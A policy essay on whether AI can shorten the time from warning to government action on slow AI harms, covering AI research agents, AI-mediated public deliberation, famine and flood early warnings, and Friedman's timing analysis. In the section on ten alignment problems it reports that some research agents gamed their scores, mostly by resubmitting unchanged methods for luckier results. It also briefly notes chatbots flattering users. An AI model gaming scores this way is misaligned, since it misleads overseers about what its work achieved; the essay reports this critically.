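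Suppose a subsidy cuts the cost of junior staff by 10 per cent. Hiring of juniors would rise by 2 per cent if each 1 per cent fall in cost leads firms to hire 0.2 per cent more of them, and by 10 per cent if it leads firms to hire 1 per cent more. AI could repeat the calculation for thousands of values between 0.2 and 1 within a minute, but the ministry would still not know which value was right. It would need data on how firms behave, preferably from a study that separates the effect of the subsidy from other influences on hiring.

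AI has become good at designing such studies. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. AI graders and doctoral students then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which were which. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time. Almost all the models released since January 2026 produced designs that did better than Snyder's.

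Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in other ways. Newer models looked for natural experiments. For example, if only firms with fewer than 50 employees could claim the wage subsidy, a researcher could compare firms just below the limit with firms just above it, which should otherwise be similar. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The graders also judged only the plans, and a good plan may fail because the data do not exist.

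The models were less impressive at choosing what to study. Graders mostly found the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's. But the human graders disagreed about which questions were good, so Hall and Myers are unsure whether the models lack judgement or there is no common standard to meet.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in *IdeaTaste* when they compared AI-written research proposals with the work that researchers went on to publish. The proposals matched the published work in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. The test measures resemblance to what people did next, so a better approach that nobody tried would count as a failure. The two studies together make it hard to say in general which part of research AI does worst.

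### Ten problems with a quick score

AI agents have done best on problems where a computer can check within an hour whether an idea worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents from Anthropic ten such problems. Each was an alignment failure, where a model behaves in a way its developers don't intend, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

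Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the failure out of a small model and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five standard tests and rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. They also reduced failures in larger models and on a test the agents had never seen.

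For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents found something better than the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher cost $150.

The researchers, however, submitted their ideas once and could not improve them after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the experiment as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. Some agents also cheated to get higher scores. The researchers caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, mostly agents that resubmitted an unchanged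 method to try for a luckier score.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found a similar strength in designing experiments for AI research. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half as much computing for its experiments, and at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. Here too, the result of each experiment could guide the next.

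### Judging proposals without a score

Officials choosing between a subsidy and a tax have no program that can quickly score their choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models in a somewhat similar situation, where they had to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research before anyone had carried out either.

An AI model wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had rated at least two points apart and was strongly confident about. On these 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for random guessing.

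The models struggled partly because they gave too much weight to the question each proposal was meant to answer. Both the models and the human raters had instructions not to focus on it. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Removing the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. A ministry could run into the same problem if it asked a model for "ways to get more graduates hired this year" and received the option that best fitted those words, when a better option would take three years.

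The evidence for the experts' advantage is weaker than it looks. Before they discussed the proposals, and with low-confidence judgements included, the experts agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. A commenter on *TASTE* pointed out that the experts had been able to discuss their judgements and the models had not. One of the researchers accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of people after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the raters had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody has carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which were more useful, so agreeing with the experts does not show that a judgement is right.

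Models that did well on other work were not obviously good at this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so the test is weak evidence of which model judges best.

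### From research to policy

These results suggest that AI helps most with questions whose answers people can score quickly, though the evidence for this is mixed. If so, AI should help less with slow structural harms, where quick scoring is rarely possible. Both points are inferences, because none of the experiments tested a government's choice between policies.

| Test | What decides the score | Result for the best AI |
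|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Standard tests, after about half an hour of training | Beat the best human idea on all seven failures compared |
| Sherburn | Results of experiments | Needed less than half the experts' computing |
| Hall and Myers, study designs | Graders' opinions | Usually beat published designs |
| Hall and Myers, questions | Graders' opinions, with no consistent agreement | Mostly fell short of published questions |
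| Baig and colleagues | Agreement with experts | 60%, against 77% for people |

The study designs are an exception to the simple rule. The models did very well on them even though nobody ran the studies, which left no results to learn from. This is probably because social scientists broadly agree on what makes a design convincing and have written it down in textbooks. An agreed standard may therefore substitute for a quick score. Policy analysis has some agreed standards, such as checking that a cost estimate includes administration or that a comparison group is similar to the group a policy affects. But it has no agreed way to weigh a few thousand junior jobs against slower growth.

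The second half of the inference is stronger. Chen's agents could test about 150 ideas in two days because each trial took half an hour. A trial of a wage subsidy might take two years, so 150 trials run one after another would take 300 years. Regions could run trials at the same time, but the ministry would still get only one round of results every two years, by which time AI and the labour market would have changed. Nobody has agreed on what to measure to detect a loss of human influence over the economy. Chen and colleagues recognise the same limit in their own field, where their agents have nothing to optimise if a failure has no test.

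Analysts can often score part of a policy question before they can score the whole. For example, they could check whether firms in a pilot hired more juniors within six months, even if it takes ten years to learn whether those juniors became skilled professionals. The danger is that policymakers may then treat that part as the whole goal. Chen and colleagues found that training against a single test did not improve results on others. Likewise, a government that judged its policies only by the number of unemployment claims could appear to succeed by making it harder to claim.

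Without a good score, people also have trouble noticing when the analysis is wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no AI agent is trying to deceive them. Similarly, a well-written policy report could convince people to adopt the wrong remedy. Human advisers also recommend wrong remedies, and the low agreement among Baig's experts suggests they may do so often. But a ministry that replaced ten disagreeing advisers with ten copies of one model would lose the disagreement, which is often the only sign that a question is hard.

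### Cheaper drafts and checks

Even if people make every final judgement, AI could save them time on the preparatory work. The Niskanen Center's *Can AI ‘vibe research’ replace social science?* reports that Andy Hall used AI to extend one of his published papers in an hour, then compared the result with an extension done by hand. Consult's reviewers said that faster sorting let them concentrate on what the responses meant for policy.

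AI can also make checking cheaper. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had language models grade essays and scientific answers that experts had already marked. In several cases, a model with a single set of marking instructions was at least as accurate as a small group of non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. A ministry could use such a model to identify which of 200 draft proposals lack cost estimates, and have people check a sample of the results. The comparison with non-experts does not show that a model could replace the economist who decides whether a cost estimate is believable.

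Experts save time only if they can absorb what the AI produces. A ministry that receives 40 well-written policy options instead of four may take longer to choose. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a similar problem in AI research. Automated runs at Arcadia Impact each produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, written up in dense jargon, and researchers who read the records often formed biased or mistaken impressions of what had happened. The agents' assigned aims also often missed the point of the research.

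The possible gain is worthwhile but modest. In the illustrative timetable from the first section, analysis takes 6 of the 36 months between the start of a harm and effective action. If AI halves the analysis time, a harm that doubles every year grows 6.7-fold instead of 8-fold, which makes it about 16 per cent smaller. The gain disappears if officials need three more months to read the extra options.

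## AI-assisted public deliberation

A ministry with a well-analysed list of options still has to choose one, and the people who would bear the burden may object. Deliberation, in which people form and revise their views by exchanging reasons, is one way to settle the choice. It differs from bargaining, in which people trade concessions and may leave with their opinions unchanged, and from persuasion, in which one person has decided in advance what the other should conclude. Polls only record the views people already have. They are a weak guide to AI policy because, as Frazier notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), they give only broad indications of how the public would judge particular proposals.

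Deliberation takes a lot of time. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, on how the county government should use AI. Over three weekends, 40 randomly selected residents together spent more than 1,000 hours on the question, about 25 hours each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. AI might let far more people take part and reach a result sooner.

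### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known test of this idea is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 adults in the UK. The participants usually worked in groups of five and never spoke to one another. They spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

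1. Each person writes a short opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best few.
4. The participants rank these for real, and each writes a critique of the winner.
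5. The system drafts new statements that take the critiques into account, and the participants vote again.

The third step is a simulated election, which favours compromises. Suppose the question is whether to tax firms that replace junior staff with AI. Statement A supports a tax on all such firms, B supports a tax on large firms only, and C opposes any tax. The model predicts that, of five people, two would rank the statements A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. Only one person puts B first, but three prefer B to A and three prefer B to C, so a rule that compares the statements in pairs chooses B.

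### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement they wrote that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The machine wrote longer statements, and participants tended to rate longer statements more highly, but they still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

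The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a three-to-two split scores 20. The average score rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the larger side in one of every five groups of five. In most rounds, people reported that their view had not changed.

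Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and opinions within their groups didn't converge. Mediation therefore seems to bring people closer together in a way that reading other people's views does not. The mediator may not need to be an AI, though, because opinions also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

A mediator could please the majority while ignoring the minority. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its views had about that much weight in the first statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 36 per cent. Even so, people were somewhat more likely to move towards the majority's position than away from it.

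The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. It met for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
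| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. On asylum, a minority of the sample became a majority of 51 per cent, but with 200 people, the share in the population could easily be anywhere from 44 to 58 per cent. Hearing from experts is a large part of a normal citizens' assembly, but this one heard none. The system also cannot check facts, so if everyone in a group wrongly believed that a tax on AI would raise enough to pay every graduate a salary, it could write that into the statement.

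### Polis in Taiwan

Governments used software to look for common ground before language models could draft statements. From 2015, a Taiwanese process called vTaiwan used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They cannot reply to one another directly, which prevents arguments from turning into personal attacks. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements popular across the groups. In the best-known case, participants discussed how to regulate Uber, and the government's later rules adopted several points they had agreed on.

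Polis results were never legally binding on Taiwan's government, so ministers could adopt, change or ignore them. The organisers have claimed that most topics led to some government action, but there seems to be no independent count of how often ministers did what participants had agreed on.

Polis also resembles a poll. Unfamiliar statements may make participants think harder, but they mostly vote on the statements and don't answer each other's reasons. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Habermas Machine study, gives this limitation as a reason to use language models, which can work with the reasoning people write.

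### Criticism and use since 2024

No independent team appears to have repeated the full Habermas Machine experiment, so the central result still comes from the organisation that built the system. Related studies support parts of that result. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that adding an AI participant broadened the range of arguments even when people knew it was AI.

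Several critics object to making agreement the machine's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never said discussion should be steered towards consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this objection in 2024, when they wrote that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. Their reply is reasonable for a discussion meant to clarify the issues, but a ministry that needs a decision would still have to settle the disagreement.

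A system that rewards agreement may also drift towards statements nobody could reject. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that this could happen in very large groups. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground first at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally across all the clusters. This makes the process easier to check, because participants can read the statement at every level. But if 100 of the 1,000 people share a worry, one at each table, and every table's statement leaves it out, a concern shared by a tenth of the participants disappears before the second stage. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that people should therefore be able to trace any such summary back to what participants said.

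Governments mostly use AI for less ambitious tasks. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a joint study with the OECD of 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. The most common were analysing large numbers of contributions (as the UK's Consult tool does), answering questions through chatbots, and translating.

California has run one of the largest recent public deliberations, on a subject close to structural harm. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026) describes how, from May 2026, any resident could report how AI was affecting their work and suggest what the state should do. The state then planned to select a smaller group that reflected California's workforce to discuss the ideas in live forums. The programme is modelled on Taiwan's. The report came out in October,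 just over five months after the launch.

According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the most popular themes were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The recommendations will "help guide" policy, so, as in Taiwan, officials decide what to do with them. A government can learn from these themes what people care about, but it could not derive a tax rate from them, and the hardest disagreements start when somebody proposes a specific number.

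### The argument for deliberation at scale

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, make the fullest recent case for using AI in public deliberation. They argue that only a few people have been able to deliberate meaningfully, since a citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members. Everyone else participates superficially, such as by filling in a comment form or arguing on social media. They suggest AI could prompt people to reflect on their views, combine thousands of contributions and keep discussions civil, with each extra participant adding little to the cost.

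They take three objections seriously. People might let an AI model form their opinions for them and lose some of their ability to reason independently. The model might persuade people when it is only supposed to help them talk. It might produce a consensus without anyone having to understand an opponent or justify a view, so people would miss the learning that gives a consensus its value.

Their answer to all three is that AI should support human reasoning and never replace it. That means making AI help optional, offering several suggestions instead of one, having people approve any text the AI writes, and sometimes deliberately slowing people down. They also want developers to judge these systems by the quality of the discussion, since users may be happiest with a model that agrees with them. These precautions are sensible, but Enríquez and colleagues accept that the evidence so far shows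 only that parts of such a system can work in carefully designed settings.

They favour AI that discovers agreement among things people have written, as Polis does, and warn that AI which generates consensus statements "risks substituting" for deliberation. That warning counts against the Habermas Machine, which generates its statements. Its participants do write opinions and critiques, so it doesn't replace them entirely, but the model does the hard work of finding a statement that both sides can accept. Someone who has struggled to write such a statement probably understands the other side better than someone who has ranked a few drafts.

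### Whether talking to AI changes political views

The worry about persuasion is well founded. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which messages written by language models shifted people's views on policy as much as human-written messages did, and others in which conversations with AI changed voters' preferences. In other experiments, chatbots that flattered users' opinions made those opinions more extreme. Users tended to see a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, though both were equally slanted.

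AI can also influence people in ways that most would welcome. Enríquez found that people's positions became less extreme after a model prompted them to explain their reasons, without giving them new information. In another experiment, AI suggestions for more polite wording improved political conversations without changing participants' views of the policy. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that contact with AI can reduce hostility between supporters of opposing parties.

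An AI mediator's influence may be harder to notice than a chatbot's because the mediator doesn't openly argue for anything. It could tilt the result by choosing which shared concern comes first in the statement. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups in the citizens' assembly moved towards a position more often when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found a small tendency to do so, which could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence against a large bias, but there were too few groups to rule out a small one, which could decide a close vote. Organisers could test for bias by giving the same opinions to a human mediator and comparing the statements.

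### What becomes faster

In a small group, the machine saves only a few minutes. It drafts a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes. The participants still take most of the 15 minutes to read, write and rank.

The time saved grows with the size of the group. At the experiment's average of 65 words per opinion, 1,000 opinions come to 65,000 words. A fast reader would need four or five hours to read them, and could not also write a fair summary, collect 1,000 critiques and revise the summary the same afternoon. A language model could, which makes discussions with several rounds possible on a scale that human mediators can't manage.

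*Habermolt* (2026) points out that this speeds up the mediator's work but not the participants'. It proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. That would remove most of the remaining delay, but it would also remove deliberation as this section defines it, because the people represented would not revise their views in response to anyone's reasons. The representatives might also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of language models did so on a problem that human groups had already discussed.

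Enríquez and colleagues doubt that deliberation itself should be faster. They call it "inherently slow" because people need time to understand other views and reconsider their own, and they want AI to speed up access to information but not the thinking. If they are right, the remaining time savings are in recruiting people, preparing material and writing reports. Snohomish County's residents deliberated for only three weekends. California's exercise took five months, so cutting a month or two from the administration seems realistic.

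### People who lose or stay away

A quick decision doesn't help much if the losers refuse to accept it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could increase this acceptance, which political scientists call losers' consent. An AI interviewer asked people about their lives and their views on work policies, such as a $30 minimum wage. Another model used the interviews to place each person on a map of opinion, where others could click on a person to hear them describe their experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 181 people to give an interview, explore the map, do both or do neither. All of them voted on three proposals and were told that each decision had gone against them.

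People who explored the map without having been interviewed trusted the decisions considerably more than people who did neither, by 0.71 standard deviations. Their willingness to abide by the decisions rose by about half as much, and that increase could be due to chance. Among people who had been interviewed, the map raised trust by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse when a decision went against them. One interviewee said, "When it went my way... they must have listened." People who lose out in real policy decisions have more at stake than participants who gave an hour of their time. An employer facing a new tax, for example, might find the stories moving and still challenge the tax in court.

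The decisions in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers chose which people appeared on the map so that the majority always seemed to oppose the participant. Trust still rose, so a government or company that controlled such a tool could use it to make an unpopular decision look fair.

Most people affected by a decision will not have taken part in the deliberation, and using AI may change who does. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) described various ways of running a discussion to 1,850 people in Germany. They were less willing to join when AI did a task than when a person did it, and they expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was small, about 0.15 standard deviations for willingness, and there was little or none among people who thought AI was good for society. The respondents never tried the systems, and Tessler's participants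 seemed content with the system they used, so experience might reduce the reluctance.

Even a small effect matters in deliberation about AI harms, because the people most worried about AI are the most likely to stay away. Random selection doesn't solve this, since those selected can decline. An assembly on AI and jobs might then recommend a mild remedy partly because the people who wanted a strong one had refused to take part with an AI mediator. Organisers could offer everyone the option of a human mediator, though this would be somewhat slower.

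### The authority of a one-day result

With these tools, a government could probably recruit a few thousand people in advance and get an agreed recommendation from them within a day of a warning. Getting a recommendation that quickly does not settle whether it could justify an expensive correction.

Supporters of speed can argue that people are harmed while deliberation drags on. Tessler and colleagues give the example of US rules for allocating donated kidneys. Public consultation led to a fairer system that doctors and patients widely praised, but it took 20 years, and people on the waiting list lived or died under the old rules in the meantime. Waiting is also a choice, and usually nobody has deliberated about it. The public never agreed, for example, that firms should stop hiring graduates. Without a quick assembly, ministers and lobbyists would often make the decision with no public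 deliberation at all. An elected government already has the authority to act within days in an emergency, and it would be better informed if it first heard from a cross-section of the public.

Faster assemblies would also let a government check a result by repeating the deliberation, which is rarely practical when assemblies are slow. It could run ten separate assemblies of 200 people on the same day, some with human mediators. If nine of them chose the same remedy, it would be hard to attribute the result to who happened to attend or how one AI mediator phrased a statement.

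The case against is that a costly correction has to survive long after the vote. The firms that pay for it will campaign against it, and its supporters will hear objections that nobody raised in the session. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the discussions, so their results don't show whether people would hold the same views a week later, let alone after a hostile advertising campaign. Using the machine also means assuming that participants are sincere. They have little reason to lie in an experiment, but with billions at stake, organised groups would learn which opinions and critiques shift the statement in their favour. Running ten assemblies would not solve these problems, because all ten could agree on a remedy that none had examined properly.

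I think the second case is stronger for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as a permanent tax on replacing staff with AI, and the first is stronger for cheap, temporary ones. If graduate hiring fell sharply, a one-day assembly could reasonably support a rule requiring large employers to report their junior hiring for the next six months. A slower assembly could then consider the tax, questioning experts and studying the employers' figures.

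## From warning to action

Even if a one-day assembly agrees on a remedy, a government may not carry it out. The hopeful argument depends on people acting sooner when they learn of a harm sooner. Few slow AI harms have yet gone from warning to remedy, so the best evidence comes from disaster relief, where forecasters publish dated warnings and researchers can check what followed.

### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

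The United Nations began declaring famine in parts of southern Somalia in July 2011. In August 2010, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funded, had already predicted poor rains, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). It based the prediction on La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific that changes rainfall elsewhere. It soon warned that herding families in the south and centre, where it expected little aid to arrive, were likely to become "extremely food insecure". In March 2011 it warned specifically of famine, according to its own *When early warning is not enough* (2012).

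The famine probably killed about 258,000 people, half of them under five, according to Inter Press Service's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). That estimate covers deaths from October 2010 onwards, nine months before the UN declared a famine.

Large amounts of aid money arrived only after the declaration, which was very late because the technical definition of famine requires that many people are already starving. FEWS NET (2012) describes surveys that found acute malnutrition above the famine threshold of 30 per cent in 11 of 16 places. In five areas, more than 2 people in every 10,000 were dying each day.

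A more accurate forecast would not have removed some of the causes of the delay. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled most of the south, and the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, had suspended work in much of the area in early 2010 after attacks and threats. Aid organisations also feared prosecution under US anti-terrorism law if their supplies ended up with al-Shabaab.

The wording of the warnings may have made it easier for donors to wait. In March 2011, FEWS NET reported that a poor rainy season could cause a major crisis, so the areas at risk needed "especially close monitoring", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why doesn't predicting African famines prevent them*. A donor could follow that advice without spending anything. The researcher Simon Mason told Third World Resurgence that forecasters weaken their predictions, and the people who use them weaken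 their responses, because both fear being proved wrong. But Mason's study did not cover FEWS NET's drought forecasts, and a FEWS NET analyst disputed the criticism.

Donors have a similar reason for caution. They may have to explain the expense if they pay to prevent a famine that never comes, but they can defend waiting by saying that the evidence was incomplete. Oxfam and Save the Children's *A Dangerous Delay* (2012) urged governments and aid agencies to act on early warnings without waiting for certainty.

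Chatham House, a British research institute, found that delay had been typical of food emergencies in the region for three decades, and that the humanitarian system had responded by investing in early warning. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) concluded that warning systems had clearly identified the risk but that nobody acted in time to prevent the famine.

Somalia is an extreme case, with a war and hardly any functioning government, so it does not show that earlier warnings are usually wasted. The warning systems also helped after the response began. Another scientist told Third World Resurgence that the systems had made the response much more effective than the one to the Ethiopian famine of 1984–85.

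### Cash before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh

Aid agencies in Bangladesh tried to remove the delay between forecast and payment. Before the 2020 monsoon, they agreed on who would receive money, which forecast would trigger the payments and where the money would come from. On 4 July, after forecasts of extreme flow in the Jamuna River, the World Food Programme (WFP) started phoning vulnerable households to check their details. It committed to paying after a second forecast on 11 July, and sent the first payments on 14 July, three days before the flood was forecast to peak. Each household received 4,500 taka (about $53), enough for two weeks of food. In the previous year's flood, cash from the UN fund that financed these payments had arrived 100 days after the peak.

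*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 unpaid households from the same lists. Most of the unpaid households lacked a working account with bKash, the only mobile-money company WFP used.

| Outcome | Not selected for cash | Selected for cash |
|---|---|---|
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | about 11% |
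| Household did something to prepare | 53% | about 59% |
| Household moved its livestock to safety | 17% | about 21% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The largest difference is the least reliable, because it comes from a smaller survey in which people recalled the flood five months later. The figures for meals and life satisfaction come from about three months after the payments. By five months, the unpaid households had caught up on both measures, although adults in the paid households were eating better. The two groups were similar in most respects, but they were not randomly assigned, and people in the paid group had slightly more schooling. Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods* describes another study of early aid in 2020 that also found several benefits and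 some unexpected results.

The study compares early cash with no cash, so it cannot show how much better it was to pay before the flood than just after it. But Pople and colleagues give some reasons to think timing mattered. Families can move a goat or buy food before the water arrives, and those who received cash did so more often. Only 60 per cent of unpaid households said they had received any early warning. The cash may therefore have helped partly because people learned from the payment that a flood was coming, and the study could not separate this from the effect of having more money.

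Bangladesh had spent decades improving its river forecasts, so better forecasting probably explains little of the 100 days gained since 2019, and the agreements made in advance explain more. Even so, WFP paid only 23,434 of the 40,000 households it had aimed to help. It contacted 38,000, so most of the shortfall came from problems such as inactive accounts, which even a perfect forecast would not have fixed.

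### Who sets a trigger, and what a false alarm costs

A trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that starts a response when an indicator passes a set level. In Bangladesh, the aid organisations agreed to base the rule on the government's danger level for the river, 19.5 metres, and to pay if the forecast level was at least 0.85 metres above that.

The scheme had a separate trigger for getting ready, which required a better-than-even chance, ten days ahead, of a flow that the river reaches about once in five years. If that forecast had been wrong, the agencies would only have made some unnecessary phone calls. They released money only on the five-day forecast, which left less time but was more certain.

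The right level depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payment costs $50 and is worth $150 to a family if a flood comes, because it helps them save animals and food. If the money were worth nothing without a flood, paying would make sense only when the chance of a flood was above one in three (50/150). But a poor family can use cash even in a dry year. If it is worth $40 to them then, paying makes sense when the chance of a flood is above about 9 per cent, because at that point the payment's expected value (150 × 0.09 + 40 × 0.91) is roughly $50.

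Pople and colleagues make the same point without the numbers. They add that each scheme must weigh its own forecasting errors, since few places have forecasts as accurate as Bangladesh's. A false alarm does more harm if the response is hard to undo or hurts people who were never in danger. Closing a factory because of a mistaken warning, for example, gives no one a $40 benefit.

Automatic rules can also be easier to reverse. In a 1961 paper quoted by AIER, an economics institute, the economist Milton Friedman argued that politics makes governments slow to undo a policy that pushes in the wrong direction. An automatic rule can instead set in advance the level at which the response stops. But a legislature can repeal the rule just before it becomes expensive, so the agreement is less binding than it looks.

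### Friedman's condition for a helpful policy

A quick response can make things worse if it takes effect at the wrong time. Friedman worked out when this happens in an essay on full-employment policy, reprinted in a 1953 collection. *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize* suggests this analysis was his most important contribution to the study of stabilisation policy, although economists have paid it relatively little attention since 1976.

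Suppose employment swings above and below its normal level. Let s be the standard deviation of those swings without any policy, which measures their typical size. Let p be the standard deviation of the policy's own effects on employment. The correlation between the two, r, runs from −1, when the policy always pushes against the swing in proportion to its size, to +1, when it always adds to it. The standard formula for the variance of a sum gives:

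variance with policy = s² + p² + 2rsp

Without the policy, the variance is s². The policy therefore steadies employment only if p² + 2rsp is negative, which means that r must be below −p/(2s). If s = 2 and p = 1, r must be below −0.25:

- **No policy:** variance is 4.
- **Policy with r = 0:** 4 + 1 + 0 = 5.
- **Policy with r = −0.5:** 4 + 1 − 2 = 3.

A policy whose timing is unrelated to the swings in employment makes employment less steady, because it adds swings of its own. Even a policy that tends weakly to push in the right direction can do harm. With r = −0.1, for instance, the variance is 4.6.

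A larger response needs better timing. If the government doubles its response to p = 2 and r stays at −0.5, the variance returns to 4 and the benefit disappears. At p = 3, the variance rises to 7.

### Faster signals and noisier ones

A shorter delay helps by improving r. As an illustration, suppose employment rises and falls in a regular five-year cycle, and the government's response is always proportional to the swing but takes effect some months later. With s = 2 and p = 1 as before, the results are:

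| Delay before the policy takes effect | Correlation r | Variance (4 without policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −0.81 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | −0.31 | 3.8 |
| 15 months | 0 | 5.0 |
| 24 months | +0.81 | 8.2 |

With a 24-month delay, help arrives when employment has mostly recovered, and the policy doubles the variance. The policy breaks even at a delay of a little under 13 months. In this example, AI that cut the delay from 24 months to 6 would turn a harmful policy into a very useful one, which is good support for the hopeful argument.

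Many structural harms do not go away by themselves, though. If AI has permanently removed a kind of junior job, support that arrives two years late still helps, and the main drawback of the delay is the damage done in the meantime. Friedman's warning applies more to temporary harms, such as a hiring slump that ends when interest rates fall. Governments often can't tell from an early signal which kind of harm they are facing.

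Early signals also tend to be noisy. Suppose an indicator shows the true swing in the economy, with a standard deviation of 2, plus an unrelated random error with a standard deviation of 3. A government that responds immediately and at full strength cancels the true swing but adds the whole error to the economy. The variance becomes 9, instead of the 4 it would be if the government did nothing.

A half-strength response leaves half of the swing and adds half of the error, so the variance is 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. That is better than doing nothing, but the best response in this example is about 30 per cent of full strength, which brings the variance down to 2.8. If better monitoring reduced the error to 1, a full response would leave a variance of 1.

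AI can therefore help by providing warnings sooner and by making them more accurate. If it only provides them sooner, the government should usually start with a mild response and strengthen it as the evidence improves. A stronger early response makes sense if the warning is accurate or if responding to a false alarm would do little harm.

### No automatic response in California

California's tracker of unemployment claims is meant to prompt action. *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) calls it "an early warning system" that can identify where people most need job-search support, retraining or advice on health coverage. *Introducing The Nation’s First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (California Labor and Workforce Development Agency, 2026) describes leaders drawing on its trends when they develop support. Neither announcement specifies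 how many claims would trigger any of this help.

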